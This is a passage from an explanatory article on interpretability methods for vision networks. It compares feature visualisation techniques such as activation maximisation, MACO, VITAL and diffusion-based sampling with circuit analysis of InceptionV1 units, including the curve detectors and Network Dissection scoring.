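# Feature visualisation and circuit analysis in vision networks: what each can show and what counts as an explanation

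## Two ways of studying what a vision network has learned

A vision network is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns an answer about it, usually a label such as "dog" or "teapot". Engineers choose its general layout but don't write its rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the network correctly labels most of a large set of example images. Because training doesn't record what the numbers do, the network can work very well even though its engineers can't say how it distinguishes a dog from a teapot.

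Two research traditions have tried to supply the missing account. The feature-visualisation programme, which dates from 2009, explains a part of a network by the images that activate it most strongly. The circuits programme, which began around 2018 and involved several of the same people, studies how the network computes that part's response from simpler parts and how later parts use the result. Researchers usually classify circuits work as "mechanistic interpretability", though they disagree about what "mechanistic" means.

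### What is inside a vision network

The convolutional network has long been the most common design for images. In a simple example, the input is a grey-scale image in which every pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A detector in the first layer might consist of nine numbers, called weights, in a three-by-three grid, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. At each place in the image, the network multiplies each of the nine pixels by the weight in the same position and adds up the products. The sum is 3 where the left column of pixels is black and the right column is white, and −3 where the colours are swapped. On plain grey, the positive and negative terms cancel to 0. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative sum with zero. The detector therefore responds to a vertical edge with dark on the left and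 light on the right, but not to the reverse.

The network applies the same nine weights at every position, producing a grid of responses. This operation is called convolution. A detector applied this way is a unit, also called a neuron or a channel, and the number it outputs is its activation.

Units in the second layer do the same thing to the activations of the first. Suppose the first layer also has a unit for horizontal edges, dark above and light below. A second-layer unit could detect the top left corner of a white square by adding the vertical-edge activation V from one step down to the horizontal-edge activation H from one step to the right, subtracting 4, and applying the ReLU: max(0, V + H − 4). At the corner both edges are present, so the result is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Along a straight edge only one is present, so the sum is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero.

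Much of the early work in both programmes concerns one real network of this kind, now usually called InceptionV1. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 64 units, each with a window seven pixels square. By the end of its 22 layers of weights, the grid of positions has shrunk to 7 by 7 and a layer holds 1,024 units, so a single late unit can respond to something that fills much of the picture. Most of the network consists of nine blocks, which the circuits literature labels mixed3a to mixed5b. The last layer computes 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with well over a million training images. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. ImageNet has so many breeds of dog that dog detectors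 appear throughout the literature.

During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error, and training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The same calculation can guide changes to an image's pixels while the weights stay fixed, and the feature-visualisation programme grew out of this use.

Newer vision networks are often transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and gave them to a transformer. In their smallest version, each patch becomes a list of 768 numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and the network gathers evidence for the image's class in one extra list. This version has twelve layers, each with two steps. First, twelve attention heads move information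 between patches. For every patch, a head calculates how much weight to give each patch in the image, then mixes their contents using those weights. Then a small network of ordinary units processes each patch separately. Both steps add their output to the list instead of replacing it, so the list is a running total from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, an idea that a Bau Lab course page credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An attention head can draw on the entire image from the first layer, whereas an early convolutional unit depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels.

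### From optimised images to circuits

Neuroscientists have long explained a cell by the images that excite it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace this practice to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at one orientation. In an artificial network, the first layer is easy to inspect because its weights line up with pixels and one can print them as a small image. The weights in deeper layers cannot be pictured as directly because they apply to other units.

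Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) got round this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* with a procedure they named activation maximisation. They started with random pixels and changed the image step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation. They used small, non-convolutional networks and simple images (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12). To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. The agreement disappeared when they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20, and they suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple.

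In the same report, Erhan and colleagues also tested a precursor of the circuits approach. In 2008, Lee and colleagues had visualised a second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer patterns that feed it, each multiplied by its connection weight. Erhan and colleagues judged the resulting pictures less informative than those from their own method. They also objected that the earlier method ignores the non-linear step between layers, and that keeping only the strongest connections can be misleading. Both problems remained when researchers returned to studying the weights a decade later.

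Two papers at the end of 2013 applied the visual approach to large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used natural images. For each unit in a sample, they took the nine strongest activations across a validation set and traced each one back to the pixels responsible. Natural images chosen in this way are now called dataset examples. The second layer of their network responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to the class scores to produce one synthetic picture per class. They also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's tracing procedure is the same calculation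 as the gradient used in activation maximisation, except in how it handles the ReLU.

Feature visualisation became widely known in 2015 through DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) took a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer responded to, until birds and pagodas appeared in clouds and on horizons. They also saw visualisation as a diagnostic tool. The dumbbells they generated had muscular arms attached, and they guessed that none of the network's training photographs showed a dumbbell without someone holding it.

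Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) brought these techniques together in *Feature Visualization* and published a picture for every unit of InceptionV1. One unit produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars, which made them doubt that single units are the right thing to interpret. They also expected that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) then announced Lucid, a visualisation library that extended the DeepDream work, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

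In the same year Chris Olah began trying to explain units by their weights. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata took the work further, and in March 2020 the group published its manifesto, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in Distill, the online journal that had also published the 2017 article. The group planned to go through the roughly 10,000 units of InceptionV1 one at a time. By the end of 2021 Olah was at the AI company Anthropic, where he and co-authors including Elhage and Nanda were applying the approach to language models.

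Circuit analysis grew out of feature visualisation. Olah and Ludwig Schubert co-wrote both Distill articles, and *Zoom In* acknowledges that all of the group's work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alexander Mordvintsev's early explorations. Circuit researchers still generate optimised images to help find out what a unit responds to.

### Different questions about the same unit

To study the toy corner detector, a feature-visualisation researcher would ask what excites the unit. Activation maximisation would produce a picture containing the corner of a bright shape. A circuits researcher would ask how the network computes the unit and what it uses the unit for. The answer to the first question is the formula, which combines a vertical edge below, a horizontal edge to the right, and a subtraction large enough that neither edge alone activates the unit. To answer the second, the researcher would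 follow the unit's outgoing weights, perhaps to a detector for squares.

Two units can respond most strongly to the same images and still compute different things. If the toy unit left out the subtraction, it would compute V + H. The same images would still excite it most, since V and H reach their highest values together at a corner. But it would also give 3 for a plain vertical edge, where the original gives 0. Researchers could not distinguish the two units from a picture of the strongest stimulus, but they could do so by inspecting the weights or measuring each unit's response to a plain edge. This is one reason why neither programme relies on optimised images alone.

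Weights are also limited as explanations. The meanings of V and H in the toy network were given in advance, but in a trained network, a weight of +0.3 between two units explains nothing until someone has established what each unit responds to. Circuits researchers need the methods of the older programme to do that.

### The claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues set out three claims, which they called speculative. They meant them partly as statements of fact about networks and partly as advice on how to study them. They modelled the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts the first two of Schwann's claims, but the third turned out to be badly wrong.

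1. *Features* are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and people can understand them. A feature here is a property of the image to which something in the network responds, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in one layer. Often the combination is just a single unit.
2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, which people can also understand. A circuit in this sense, or feature circuit, is a set of features together with the weights between them. Many of those that the group studied have fewer than a dozen features.
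3. *Universality*: similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

The claims did not start with equal support. Olah and colleagues cited thousands of hours spent on individual units in support of the first, but acknowledged that many researchers were deeply sceptical and that some thought networks respond to little more than texture. The cat-and-car unit of 2017 is a problem for the simplest version of this claim because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. Treating features as directions may allow a cleaner description than single units provide, but somebody still has to find the right directions. The group described its evidence for universality as anecdotal,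 since they had only seen a couple of simple features recur across several networks. They thought that research on circuits could survive if universality proved false, though it might then have to concentrate on a few important models.

Their showpiece for the first claim was a family of units in mixed3b that they call curve detectors, each of which responds to curved lines at its own orientation. They offered seven arguments that the name is correct, and proposed them as a general toolkit for testing what any unit detects:

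1. *Feature visualisation*: optimise an image to excite the unit, and see whether curves appear.
2. *Dataset examples*: collect the natural images that excite the unit strongly or moderately, and see what they have in common.
3. *Synthetic examples*: draw curves with chosen orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and record the response to each.
4. *Joint tuning*: rotate a dataset example, and check whether the next unit in the family takes over as this one falls silent.
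5. *Feature implementation*: read from the incoming weights how the network builds the unit out of earlier ones.
6. *Feature use*: find the later units that draw on this one, and ask whether a curve detector is what they would need.
7. *Handwritten circuit*: set all the weights by hand according to the proposed explanation, and compare the artificial units with the trained ones.

Only the arguments from implementation, use and the handwritten circuit are based on connections. The other four concern the relation between images and activations, and would apply equally to a cell in a cat's brain; Olah and colleagues note that several of them are classic methods of visual neuroscience. In their experience, synthetic test images become harder to draw for deeper layers, being easy for curves and laborious for dog heads, while the arguments from connections remain easy to make. They acknowledge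 that even all seven arguments together do not rule out some rare and quite different stimulus that also excites the unit.

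## Images optimised to excite a unit

To follow activation maximisation step by step, write *x* for the image and *a(x)* for the activation it produces in the chosen unit. A program fills *x* with random pixels and computes the gradient of *a(x)*, a list that gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. It then moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the calculation on the new image. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write one step as

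new *x* = *x* + ε × (gradient of *a* at *x*)

where ε is a small step size that the researcher picks by trial.

While the toy network's vertical-edge detector is active, its gradient is its nine weights: −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. If the left pixels start at 0.5 and the right pixels at 0.6, the activation is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, one step darkens the left column to 0.4 and brightens the right to 0.7, which raises the activation to 0.9. After five steps the left column is black, the right is white (the program caps pixels at 1) and the activation has reached its maximum of 3. The middle column keeps its random starting values because changing them doesn't affect the activation.

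In a deep network, the gradient must pass back through every layer and changes whenever the image does, so optimising the image takes longer. Each image in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

### Why the plain method produces noise

On a large network, this procedure easily raises the activation, but the image is usually unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network. CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person would see only high-frequency noise, in which colours change sharply from one pixel to the next.

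The noise arises partly because the search space is so large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the program can change each one separately. Photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and nothing in *a(x)* favours them. The network's design also contributes, because many layers move their window by more than one pixel at a time. Some pixels therefore fall under more windows than their neighbours and receive larger gradients. Pooling, which keeps one summary value from each small patch of activations, has a similar effect. According to *Feature Visualization*, both operations create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not think this fully explained the noise. They thought it was closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network changes its answer.

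Researchers therefore usually maximise *a(x)* − *R(x)*, where *R(x)* is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The penalty is a prior, meaning that it builds in an assumption about what images look like. Researchers can also impose a prior in other ways, and each affects the resulting image differently.

### Making the image more natural

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both remove noise, but they also discourage real edges, so a unit that responds to fine detail may appear to respond to something blurry. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas and preserves edges, reduces this problem.

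Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which still excite the unit after the change keep gaining strength. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the network's windows stops working when it moves by one pixel, whereas an eye remains recognisable. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The drawback is that if a unit does depend on exact position or angle, its picture will not show this.

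The same recipe also changed how the program stores the image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that run across the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and rescaled them to make each wave easier to change in proportion to its usual strength in photographs. They treated colours similarly, using correlations between colours that they had measured in the training images. Every image remains possible, so in principle this changes only the route the search takes. The pictures improved, but the three could not tell whether the method merely sped up the search or steered it to different images. The images kept changing however long they ran the search, which suggests that the method only sped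 it up. But with all other remedies turned off, the Fourier version still reduced the noise.

Image generators are a much stronger prior. In work that Nguyen and colleagues review, a second network learns to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the program searches for a code whose image excites the unit. The results have natural colours and whole objects, where earlier methods produced scattered fragments. But it is hard to know which details come from the unit and which from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on photographs with their colour channels swapped. The optimised images had the swapped colours, even though the generator had learned from normal photographs. This is good evidence that colour can come from the network under study. The test doesn't show whether finer details, such as the shape of an ear, do too, and the survey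 still lists the problem as open.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged all these methods by the strength of the prior they place on the image. A search with no prior finds adversarial noise, while one with the strongest possible prior can return only real photographs, along with all the features that appear together in them by coincidence.

### Units that respond to more than one pattern

Searches from different random starting points tend to produce similar images, so repeating the search doesn't reveal whether a unit also responds to something else. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimising several images together, with a diversity term that penalises similarity between them. For each image, the program multiplies the activations of every pair of units in a layer at each position, then adds up the products across positions. The resulting table records which features occur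 together, but not where. The more similar two images' tables are, the larger the penalty.

Extra images optimised with a diversity term can change the interpretation of a unit. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

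The diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, because it pushes the images to differ from one another. It also doesn't necessarily divide them along sensible lines. For a unit that responds to balls, the images did not separate neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had already tried using photographs to supply the variety. For an ImageNet class such as "bell pepper", they sorted all of the roughly 1,300 training images into ten clusters according to their activations in a late layer of CaffeNet. They averaged the 15 images closest to the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from that blurry average instead of from noise. They suspected that a search from noise mixes colours and fragments because different parts of the image move towards different kinds of pepper.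 Their method produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. For "grocery store" it produced rows of fruit, a shop front and a scene with a cashier. The network scored some of the fruit images higher as custard apples or figs than as a grocery store.

They also applied the method to units inside the network. The starting point made no noticeable difference in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the images differed, first in pose and colour and then, in later layers, in the kind and number of objects. The drawback is that an average of photographs already contains whatever those photographs have in common, relevant or not.

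### Units, directions and class scores

The procedure works for any number the network computes, and the choice affects the picture. A researcher can maximise a unit's activation at one position in the image or its total activation over all positions. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the total, which favours images that repeat a pattern wherever it fits. An image full of eyes therefore doesn't mean that the unit needs more than one eye to activate.

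The target can also be a direction, meaning a combination of units. Adding a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also tried random directions and found that many gave images that looked meaningful, although single units did so more often. So an image that makes sense is weak evidence that its direction is important in the network.

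A further problem with class scores is that classes compete. The network turns its raw scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum for all classes. A program that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, may raise the score for the similar-looking "impala" just as much. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the picture may then miss what is specific to hartebeest. In early experiments, maximising the probability gave worse pictures, even though it should have helped. The usual explanation was that the program can raise a probability by making every other class unlikely, without adding anything that looks like the target, but the probability may also be harder to optimise. The survey favours the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient keeps the full effect of raising the target's score and subtracts whatever raises its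 competitors' scores.

### What caused the activation

When a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the unit might be responding to the bird, the branch or both. The main argument for synthetic images in *Feature Visualization* is that they separate the causes of a unit's activation from things that only accompany those causes. The optimisation program starts with noise and adds patterns that raise the activation. If branches have no effect on the unit, the gradient does not favour adding one.

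Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where this reasoning worked well. They optimised images until a captioning network produced the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained trees and branches but no birds, which suggested that a branch was enough for the network to report a bird. The researchers then used Photoshop to erase the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network still reported a bird, which confirmed this.

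However, the argument holds only in part, because some of what is visible comes from the optimisation procedure rather than the unit. The starting noise remains wherever the gradient is close to zero, as in the middle column of the toy detector. A penalty smooths the edges, a generator fills in plausible detail, and the diversity term can add eyes. Attributing a detail to the unit requires checking that it persists under a different prior, or that removing it lowers the activation.

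An optimised image is sufficient to excite the unit, which anyone can check by running the image through the network and reading off the activation. But the image was found under one prior and may not show everything that excites the unit. For example, optimising with the diversity term produced pictures of cats, foxes and car bodies for the cat-and-car unit of InceptionV1 (unit 55 in layer mixed4e). A researcher who had only the cat picture would have found a real cause of the unit's activation but would describe the unit wrongly. Even all three pictures don't rule out a fourth cause.

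An optimised image also does not show what typically activates the unit. It is made to produce an extreme activation, and the patterns that produce moderate activations in everyday photographs may look quite different. Dataset examples show these patterns better because researchers can collect them at every level of activation.

The image also doesn't show what the network uses the unit for. Later layers receive only a number from unit 55, whether a cat or a car produced it. Finding out how they use that number requires looking at the outgoing weights, as with the toy corner detector.

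### MACO and VITAL

The 2017 recipe suited InceptionV1 but worked badly on larger networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer and compared the resulting images with ImageNet photographs. The optimised images had a far larger share of their energy at high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. The team had not seen this in older networks, and suspected that the recipe's extra emphasis on low frequencies no longer suppressed the noise.

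Their solution, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large collection of photographs and optimises only the phases. This gives the image a natural balance of broad and fine detail and halves the number of values to optimise. The choice draws on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. Of the earlier transformations, MACO keeps only random cropping, and it adds a little random noise.

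Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks could recognise the pictures by giving class pictures made for a ResNet, a very deep convolutional network, to six other classifiers. One, VGG16, recognised 90% of MACO's pictures and 20% of those from the older method. The gap was smaller for pictures made for a vision transformer, at 50% against 30%. People also predicted the networks' responses better with MACO's pictures than with the older ones.

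In the same paper, MACO's pictures for FlexiViT, another vision transformer, reached an average class score of 5.1. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and the noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the pictures became less natural on both of the team's measures. A natural-looking picture therefore scores well below the strongest stimulus. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may rely on features outside the range of natural magnitudes, which MACO cannot draw.

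*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with matching to reference images that already excite the target. These are photographs of a class, or small patches that strongly activate an inner unit. The program adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in a few earlier layers have the same spread of values as those of the references. To compare two images, it sorts each unit's activations by size and measures the differences between the sorted lists. Suppose a unit's activations at four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 5 in the reference, and 5 everywhere in a synthetic image full of repeated eyes. The differences are 5, 5, 4 and 0, and the average of their squares is 16.5, a heavy penalty for repetition that activation maximisation would have rewarded.

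A match of this kind could also copy irrelevant background. If most photographs of birds include grass, the reference for a beak unit will include grass-related activations. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, which estimates how much each earlier activation contributed to the target. They multiply each activation by its estimated relevance before matching, so grass has little effect on the match if it contributed little to the beak unit.

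VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than MACO's. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, against 29% of MACO's, even though MACO maximises the class score directly. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified 67% of VITAL's pictures, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's pictures higher. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class picture and two to three minutes to produce one for an inner unit, whereas MACO needs under half a minute.

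Testing whether pictures are recognisable favours VITAL, which copies the statistics of photographs from the class, because a picture can resemble those photographs in ways that have nothing to do with the network's decision. VITAL also loses much of the causal argument, since a pattern now enters the image because the references contain it, and the evidence for its relevance comes from relevance propagation's estimates. Görgün and colleagues say that their pictures still fall short of photographs and that VITAL, like its competitors, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Sorting the activations may contribute to the spatial problem, because it discards their positions.

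### Sampling from reweighted natural images

Every method so far produces one image, or a handful, that scores as high as possible on some measure. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to explain a feature by a whole distribution of images. Let *p(x)* be the probability of image *x* among natural images. Their distribution is

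*q(x)* = *p(x)* × exp(β × *a(x)*) / *Z*

where β is zero or more, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An image becomes more probable the more it activates the feature, but it starts from its natural probability, so noise that almost never occurs in nature stays improbable unless its activation is enormous.

A low β yields mostly ordinary images with a slight tilt towards the feature, while a high β yields little except extreme examples. If 98% of natural images give an activation of 0, 1.9% give 3, and 0.1% give 6, then β = 0 leaves that distribution unchanged. At β = 1 the three groups make up about 56%, 22% and 23% of the samples, so moderate and strong examples both appear often. At β = 2 the images that give 6 make up about 95%.

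Zhou and colleagues derive the exponential by requiring the samples to reach a chosen average activation and, among all distributions that do so, finding the one closest to that of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and prove that the formula is the only solution. A higher required average means a higher β. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues had already described activation maximisation as a form of sampling. Their update combines a step towards higher activation, a step towards realistic images and a little random noise.

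Zhou and colleagues use the formula to criticise how researchers collect dataset examples. If a researcher keeps every image whose activation exceeds a cut-off, many will lie only just above it, because stronger activations are usually rarer. A small change in the cut-off can then replace much of the selection. Looking only at the few highest-scoring images avoids the borderline cases but may turn up the same extreme pattern repeatedly. The team demonstrated the first problem in a two-dimensional simulation. At the highest activation level they tried, 1.9% of the images that passed the cut-off lay in a thin band just above it, against 0.8% for the reweighted distribution. At the lowest level the two figures were almost equal. The mathematics is sound, but the simulation doesn't measure how badly the problem affects collections of real photographs.

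They object to optimised images because the highest point of a distribution can be a very unusual sample. In a bell-shaped distribution with 100 dimensions, the most probable point is the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 10 units away from it. By the bound that Zhou and colleagues derive, fewer than one in a million comes within 5. An image has many thousands of dimensions, so the best one may look like nothing the unit ever encounters. They add that a penalty *R(x)* is a crude substitute for *p(x)*, and that using it mixes the researcher's assumptions with the feature.

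Nobody can write down *p(x)* for natural images, so the method approximates it with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished image, and the program nudges the current, noisy image in the direction that would make that prediction activate the feature more. β sets the strength of the nudge. The procedure samples from *q(x)* only approximately.

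Zhou and colleagues tested this on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. They targeted learned directions in one of its layers rather than single units. For 100 randomly chosen features, they tuned each method to reach a similar activation, then showed four people four images per feature without naming the method. The raters scored how clearly the images shared a meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images. Two AI models that rated the same images also rated the new method highest. On one automatic measure of image quality, the new method scored 0.58 and MACO scored 0.42. On another, it scored 6.78, well above MACO's 4.49 but almost the same as DiffExplainer's 6.75.

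These ratings measure clarity. Raters did not have to predict how a feature would respond to a new image, so a clear but misleading set of pictures could have scored well. The study also left out dataset examples, which are the easiest alternative to obtain and already look natural.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the prior. They held a feature's activation roughly constant, between 16 and 18, while pushing the images harder and harder to match a fixed text description, and the content of the images changed completely. They present this as a warning against guiding the search with text, but it also means that very different images can excite one feature almost equally, and that something other than the feature determines which of them a researcher sees. In their own method, the diffusion model determines this. They accept that it may favour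 natural-looking images over unnatural ones that matter to the network. Their sampler is also slower and needs more memory than activation maximisation.

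## Measured responses to natural and controlled images

An optimised image depends partly on the researcher's choice of prior. Researchers can avoid this by using existing photographs or images drawn to a fixed design. They run each image through the network, record the unit's activation and look for a pattern.

Dataset examples are the easiest evidence of this kind to collect, and they can reveal a second kind of stimulus that a search from noise missed. But they don't separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that many of the strongest examples for unit 379 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 are photographs of clocks. From those photographs alone, the unit could be a clock detector. After further tests, the team concluded that it responds to curves, which clocks contain.

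### What the strongest examples leave out

A researcher who looks only at the nine images that most strongly activate a unit, out of a set of 50,000, sees 0.018% of the unit's responses to that set and none of the moderate ones.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides a neuron's activation range, from zero to the maximum, into eight equal bands and plots the classes of the images in each band. For neuron 136, the highest activations came from images related to snow, while lower ones came from images related to dogs. Methods that label a neuron from its strongest examples identified only the snow.

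*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to choose a description for each unit. For the most interpretable units in two ResNets, the descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and top 5% often showed quite different things. This does not prove that the units have a second role, because the described concept may be rare in the image set. If only 50 of 50,000 images show lighthouses, all the images below the top 0.1% will show other things, even for a perfect lighthouse detector.

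The lowest responses can be informative too. Many cells in the visual cortex fire steadily most of the time, and certain images suppress them below this baseline. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studied such cells in monkeys and screened 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with a network that predicts each cell's responses. It collected both the images predicted to excite each cell most and those predicted to suppress it most, because the first group alone would show only half of what drives the cell. In an artificial unit, the comparable range is the negative sums that enter the ReLU. Cammarata and colleagues found that the lowest sums in unit 379 consistently came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation.

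### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Looking through examples by hand is slow, and two people may describe the same unit differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a score. It combined several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, in which most labels mark which pixels belong to a lamp, a leg or a wooden surface.

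For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, marked every pixel at or above that level, and compared the marked region with the outline of each concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU: the number of pixels in both the region and the outline, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts are totals over many images. Suppose that only three images matter for the concept "lamp":

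| Image | Pixels the unit marks | Pixels of lamp | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lit lamp | 400 | 500 | 300 | 600 |
| An unlit lamp | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| A bright window | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 800 | 300 | 1,000 |

The IoU is 300 / 1,000 = 0.30. The unit loses points both for missing the unlit lamp and for responding to the window.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This standard is lenient. If the unit's marked regions and the lamps each covered 10,000 pixels, an overlap of about 770 pixels would be enough, so a "lamp detector" could miss most lamps and respond mainly to other things. Changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the score is more reliable for comparing networks than for deciding what one unit does. The score also ignores activations below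 the top 0.5%.

The vocabulary also limits the result. Broden covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, but has no category for shapes, so a curve detector can only match something else or nothing. Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, such as the left and right legs of a cat. When several concepts passed the cut-off, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match for their analysis, so a polysemantic unit received a single name. In one network, people had described a unit as a detector for windows, but its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered".

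Bau and colleagues asked human raters to judge labels for AlexNet units whose descriptions people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to Broden's small stock of simple colours and textures.

They also used the score to test whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers can exactly reverse, so the network's answers stay the same. If most mixtures were as meaningful as single units, they should have matched about as many concepts, but they matched 80% fewer. This is stronger evidence for single units than *Feature Visualization*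 offers, because the random mixtures it tested often gave pictures that looked meaningful. But both tests used only random mixtures, and carefully chosen ones might match concepts better than single units do.

### One curve detector at every level of activation

Cammarata and colleagues studied unit 379, one of ten curve detectors in mixed3b, across its whole range of activations. The unit activates in only 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Cammarata sampled a fixed number of images from each band of activation and labelled more than 800 by hand, without seeing the activations. He sorted them into four groups: curves close to the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away, and images without a curve.

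Activation strength separated the groups well. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, and weaker ones increasingly from imperfect curves. But strong activations are so rare that they don't show up on an ordinary plot of how often each activation level occurs. Most images with curves also seemed to produce little or no activation, which the team attributed partly to labelling errors.

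Cammarata and colleagues judged which activations matter by multiplying each activation by its frequency. For example, if 10% of images gave an activation of 10 and 1% gave 200, the stronger group would contribute twice as much to the average (0.01 × 200 = 2, compared with 0.10 × 10 = 1). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation.

The other 45% is a large share. When the team traced the activations back to earlier units and visualised what had contributed, many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves. Cammarata had found these images hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages. This explanation is plausible, but the person interpreting such a visualisation knows which unit it belongs to, so the interpretation is not protected from bias as the blind labels were.

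The experiment rules out a frequent second cause of strong activation, since the labelled images would have shown it, but it could easily miss a rare one. If one in a thousand strong activations had a different cause, a sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including one. A second cause that produces only weak activation is also hard to exclude, because the labels are least reliable for weak activations. The evidence from labelled photographs also covers only one unit, although Cammarata and colleagues expected the other curve detectors to behave similarly.

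### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

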